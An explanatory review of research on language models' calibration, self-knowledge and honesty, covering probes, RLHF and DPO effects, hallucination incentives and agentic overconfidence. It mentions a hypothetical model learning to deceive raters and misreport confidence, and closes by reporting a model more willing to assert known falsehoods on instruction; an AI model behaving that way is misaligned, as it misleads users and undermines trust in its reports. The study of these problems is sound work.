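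The phrase "models like me" matters there because difficulty for models isn't the same as difficulty for people. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) used competition maths problems with difficulty ratings based on secondary school students' results. Probes could recover both the human rating and the model's own success rate from the model's activity before it answered. The probes' estimate of model difficulty predicted the model's failures better than the human ratings did. This doesn't conflict with the lack of a self-advantage in maths, since several language models could share a pattern of difficulty that differs from people's.

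Prediction got worse when models reasoned for longer. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, going from low to high reasoning effort raised average accuracy on maths from 86.6% to 92.0% but cut the AUROC of simple probes from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe recovered much of the loss, reaching 0.76. Predicting success beforehand still requires anticipating how the reasoning will go, because a question that a model can't answer immediately may become answerable after a long chain of reasoning.

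### What a trained predictor learns

Even a predictor that works can track something other than its training target. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models to predict the probability they would put on the correct option in multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with this probability (0.04). Afterwards the correlation was 0.73 on topics kept out of training, though part of the improvement could come from reading the confidence from an added output instead of asking the models to state it in words.

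The researchers compared each prediction with two quantities. Accuracy was the probability on the correct option. Consistency was how concentrated the model's probabilities were on any option, right or wrong:

consistency = 1 − entropy ÷ log(number of options)

If a model puts 97% on a wrong option and 1% on each of the other three, its accuracy is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88.

On medical questions, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B correlated more closely with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It was far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, it correlated more closely with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to distance from the training data. Their arithmetic test used easy multiplications, which closely resemble the harder multiplications and easy additions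 in the training set, while the medical test covered separate specialities such as ophthalmology.

When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence followed their accuracy on arithmetic questions, but on science and medicine it followed the consistency of their answers. Confidence followed consistency more closely on test questions that were further from the nearest training questions. The link with consistency also appeared earlier in training than the link with accuracy.

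Yax and colleagues call it first-person metacognition when a model's predictions follow its consistency, because they depend on the model's own state, and third-person when they follow its accuracy, because the model has learned its track record as an observer would. This distinction suggests a way to reconcile the earlier results. Xiao and colleagues tested on the same dataset they trained on, where a track record is most useful and any observer can learn it. Private information may matter more on unfamiliar questions, but there it measures how consistently the model would give the same answer, so, like semantic entropy, it misses mistakes the model makes every time.

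These were fairly small models answering without written reasoning, and the 2022 predictors were applied to open-ended questions. It is only a reasonable guess that consistency was also what carried over from trivia to the other tasks in 2022.

### Recognising a name

On factual questions, some of the signal may simply come from whether the subject is familiar. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) describes directions in a model's internal activity that indicate whether it recognises a person or thing as one it can recall facts about. Artificially strengthening these directions could make a chat model refuse questions about familiar subjects or invent details about unfamiliar ones. The researchers found the directions using the base model, which suggests that chat training made use of an existing mechanism.

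A model can recognise a subject without remembering the fact in question. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) cites earlier work at Anthropic in which the mechanism for judging whether an entity is known appeared to operate separately from the one that retrieves information about it. In that work, Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to name a paper by a less well-known researcher, but when asked for one by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, it named a famous paper he did not write. Signals for a familiar name were active in the Karpathy case, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline.

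Lindsey's definition of introspection requires a report to be correct and to depend on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. A P(IK) based on familiarity could be right most of the time and still fail the second requirement, because it would stay high when the model recognized the name in a question but did not know the answer.

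## How assistant training affects calibration and honesty

P(True) and P(IK) are numbers that researchers read out of a model. Whether a model is honest also depends on what it tells the people using it. Kadavath and colleagues used "honesty" to cover five overlapping ideas, without attempting a precise taxonomy:

- truthfulness: giving accurate information and using sources correctly
- calibration: giving probabilities that match how often things happen
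- self-knowledge: knowing what it knows and predicting its own behaviour
- explainability: revealing its reasoning completely and faithfully
- non-deceptiveness: not learning to lie, for instance because human raters reward pleasant misconceptions

Their experiments covered aspects of the first three. A model could do well on those and still mislead people, for example by presenting an answer as settled even though it assigns that answer a P(True) of 0.3. The researchers acknowledged that they hadn't addressed deception. A system that learned to deceive, perhaps to earn better ratings, might also misreport its confidence, and the encouraging trends of 2022 might not hold for it.

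The researchers also pointed out that training on text teaches a model to imitate people, so their results can't separate the truth from what people say. If most texts and the answer key contain the same mistake, a model that repeats it will look both knowledgeable and calibrated. The researchers were most interested in cases where an advanced system knows something that people don't, which their experiments couldn't test.

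### One temperature for three tests

Post-training often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the answers people prefer. The 2022 study included one experiment with an RLHF model, an assistant that Anthropic had trained from the same base models to be helpful and harmless. The assistant's probabilities looked very badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations.

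The poor calibration didn't surprise Kadavath and colleagues, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on whatever earns the most reward. Raising the temperature spreads the probability out again. With two options, a temperature of 2.5 turns a 99/1 split into about 86/14 and a 97/3 split into about 80/20. The model still favours the same option in each case, and its confidence is still higher in the first case than in the second. If a single adjustment like this restores calibration, higher confidence must already have gone with higher accuracy, so training had mostly exaggerated the model's confidence without destroying its link to accuracy. The researchers warned that more intensive training might do damage that changing the temperature couldn't fix.

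OpenAI reported the same problem in a more capable model in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The base version of GPT-4 was highly calibrated on part of MMLU, but post-training made its calibration significantly worse. The model hadn't lost its knowledge, since both versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. Post-training greatly improved another part of honesty, avoiding common misconceptions, as measured by TruthfulQA.

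Choosing a temperature normally requires questions with known answers. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) describes a method that recalibrates a post-trained model using a base model instead of known answers. With a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 as the base model, the method cut GPT-4o's calibration error from 21.2% to 7.0% without retraining it.

### Why rewards and reasoning can break calibration

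Nakkiran and colleagues expect training on text prediction to produce calibrated models because it penalises unjustified confidence. Their argument doesn't apply to training that maximises a reward.

Suppose a model gives "Mercury" a probability of 70% and "Venus" 30%, and its favoured answer to questions of this kind is right 70% of the time. This split minimises the average penalty under text prediction. But if training instead gives 1 point for each right answer, sampling from the 70/30 split scores 0.58 points on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while always giving the favoured answer scores 0.70. The reward therefore pushes the model towards 100% confidence, even though it knows no more about planets than before.

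Nakkiran and colleagues compared a base 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with two versions that had been trained further. The first had gone through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example replies using the same penalty as text prediction. The second had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated and the other two were better calibrated, so learning to imitate an assistant's replies harmed calibration much less than learning from preferences. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found the worst calibration after DPO, and reduced the error with further training designed to improve calibration.

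Step-by-step reasoning undermines the theory's other requirement, that a model can predict its answers before it starts writing. On a hard maths problem, it may not be able to predict its answer until it has finished reasoning. Base models were well calibrated when they answered maths questions directly, but became underconfident when they reasoned first. In 50 attempts at a problem, a model might reach the right answer 30 times and make a variety of mistakes in the other 20. The most common answer then has a 60% share, which understates how likely it is to be right, because on such problems the most common answer is almost always correct.

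To test this explanation, the researchers trained small add-ons to predict a base model's distribution of final answers from the question alone. Models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated.

According to the theory, calibration can break after post-training but doesn't have to. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that post-trained Qwen3 models had lower calibration error and higher AUROC than the base versions, across model sizes and with all three confidence measures. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found worse calibration after post-training in two Qwen3 models when they measured P(True). The effect of post-training seems to depend partly on how researchers measure confidence, so results from one method may not apply to another.

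### Calibrated labels in Constitutional AI

Five months after the 2022 study, Anthropic put its calibration result to use in training an assistant. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced human judgements of harmfulness with judgements from a language model. The method used the lettered format from the calibration tests:

1. Show a model a conversation, two possible replies labelled (A) and (B), and a written principle, such as choosing the less harmful reply.
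2. Use the probabilities it gives to (A) and (B) as the label for that pair.
3. Train a preference model on these labels, along with human judgements of helpfulness.
4. Use the preference model's scores as the reward when training the assistant.

A 60/40 label trains the preference model to score one reply only slightly higher than the other. Rounding the label to 100/0 would train the model as if the choice were obvious. Bai and colleagues found that probabilities worked much better than rounded labels and, citing the 2022 study, suspected this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated. They also checked the labels on their own test questions and found the calibration reasonably good.

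The benefit disappeared when the labelling model reasoned step by step. The model usually stated which reply was better in its reasoning, so the probabilities came out close to 0 or 1 and were poorly calibrated. Limiting them to 20–80% helped slightly, and limiting them to 40–60% helped more. With the tighter limits, labels of 99% and 61% both became 60%, so the labels recorded which reply the model preferred but very little about how strongly. Reasoning may not have been the only cause, because these labels came from an RLHF model and the earlier ones came from a base model.

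This uses the study's findings directly, but for a different purpose. The labels concerned harmlessness, and "calibrated" here meant agreeing with people about which reply was better. Training on these labels didn't directly teach the assistant to tell users how sure it was of a fact.

### Stating confidence in words

People using a chat assistant usually see only its text, so later work has often relied on verbalised confidence, which the model states in words or as a percentage. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues had already cited another group's recent work training models to express their confidence about arithmetic in words, and they thought their own abandoned attempt was worth revisiting.

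Reasoning models are another reason for the change. They have often settled on an answer before they write it, so the probability of the answer's tokens reflects less of their earlier uncertainty. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compared stated confidence with a measure based on token probabilities. The token measure was consistently better at separating right from wrong answers in ordinary models, but stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons on reasoning models. In both kinds of model, stated confidence followed the model's commitment to its answer more closely than the answer's correctness. A model firmly committed to a misconception would therefore state high confidence in it, much as the trained predictors described earlier gave high confidence to mistakes that a model made consistently.

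*CALIBER* (2026) describes training a model to state its confidence before reasoning and again after answering. These statements correspond to P(IK) and P(True), respectively, and need different training targets. If a model solves a problem in six of ten attempts, its stated confidence before reasoning should be 60% on every attempt, while its stated confidence after answering should be high when the answer is right and low when it is wrong.

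Reinforcement learning can in principle teach a model to state calibrated confidence, provided that the reward depends on the confidence it states. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and loses reward equal to its Brier score. It loses 0.24 on average if it states 60% confidence (0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6²) and 0.40 if it states 100%, so exaggerating its confidence lowers its reward.

### When guessing pays

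Even a calibrated model can say many false things. If a base model has no information about someone's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, its uncertainty is reasonable, but any date it writes will almost certainly be wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result about such arbitrary facts. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

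An assistant can avoid these errors by abstaining, for example by saying "I don't know". But when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates. They argue that models keep guessing because the tests that developers try to do well on reward guessing.

Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing gives a higher average score unless the guess has no chance of being right. The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth could give partial credit, though possibly less than it would give a fair answer containing a false statement.

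They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold, t, and penalise wrong answers by t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper's text gives 2, apparently a slip.) If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is:

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

This is above zero only when p is above 75%. At 60% confidence, answering loses 0.6 points on average, so the model should abstain.

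The argument shows what the scoring rewards, but not how much of current models' overconfidence comes from it. The proposed scoring also relies on accurate confidence estimates, so calibration has to improve along with incentives. A model that estimates a 90% chance of being right, when the true figure is 60%, will answer and lose those 0.6 points.

### Coding tasks and open conjectures

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested how models act on their confidence when mistakes are costly. They first asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict their success on 1,140 Python tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to rank tasks better. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend in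 overconfidence.

The researchers then offered models a series of nine coding contracts, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. Models could solve about half the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. The models chose roughly rationally given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. After seeing its earlier failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half the contracts and made more money, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour. Sonnet improved mostly by accepting less work, not by getting better at picking the tasks it could do.

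In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) explicitly extended the 2022 study's P(IK) to P(IS), the probability that "I succeed" at a task with many steps. They asked models to estimate the chance that an agent built on the same model would fix a software problem, whereas the 2022 study trained a predictor. The table shows results for 100 tasks.

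| Model | Predicted success, after seeing the fix | Actual success | AUROC before the attempt | AUROC after seeing the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Showing the models the finished work didn't help them tell successes from failures, and may have made them slightly worse at it, although the differences weren't statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking fix raises the model's confidence. Favoring their own work doesn't explain the models' overconfidence, because Gemini rated GPT's fixes higher than its own.

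Telling the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. GPT lowered its confidence about equally on good and bad fixes, so rescaling its original percentages would have worked at least as well. Claude and Gemini lowered their confidence more on the bad fixes, which suggests that they found some real faults, but again the difference wasn't statistically significant.

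ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was also severely overconfident in research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had it list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. They removed 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or the statement was flawed. The model's average forecast for the other 87 was 61.7%, but it solved nine (10.3%).

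| Forecast | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0% |

The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. Forecasting 10% every time would have scored about 0.09. But the AUROC was 0.714, so the forecasts were still useful for deciding which problems to try first. The AUROC is based on only nine successes, and some of those were closely related problems solved by the same argument.

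The model also chose the problems, which probably made its overconfidence look worse. Any forecaster's estimates will be too high for some problems and too low for others, and keeping only problems with forecasts of 50% or more favors those the model overrated. The result is good evidence about what happens when a model picks its own projects, but it doesn't show how overconfident the model would be on conjectures someone else chose.

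### Facts and abstention in recent Claude models

Factual tests from 2026 show the same tension between answering more questions and avoiding mistakes. *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest accuracy of any model tested on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall. But it ranked only 15th on how often a model that doesn't get a question right declines to answer instead of giving a wrong answer.

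A model can easily do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose one model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and 24 incorrectly, and declines 6, while another answers 40 correctly and 12 incorrectly, and declines 48. The first is more accurate, but it gives a wrong answer to 80% of the questions it doesn't get right, compared with 20% for the second.

Anthropic reports a similar trade-off in the system card (a document describing a developer's tests of a model) for the later Claude Mythos 5.1. On factual questions answered without looking anything up, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones, but its net score was slightly lower. If that score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, the extra attempts were wrong at least about as often as they were right.

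The card also reports that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to follow a developer's instructions to assert things it knew were false, when it judged the harm to be low. Better calibration wouldn't fix this failure of honesty, because the model already had the right answer.
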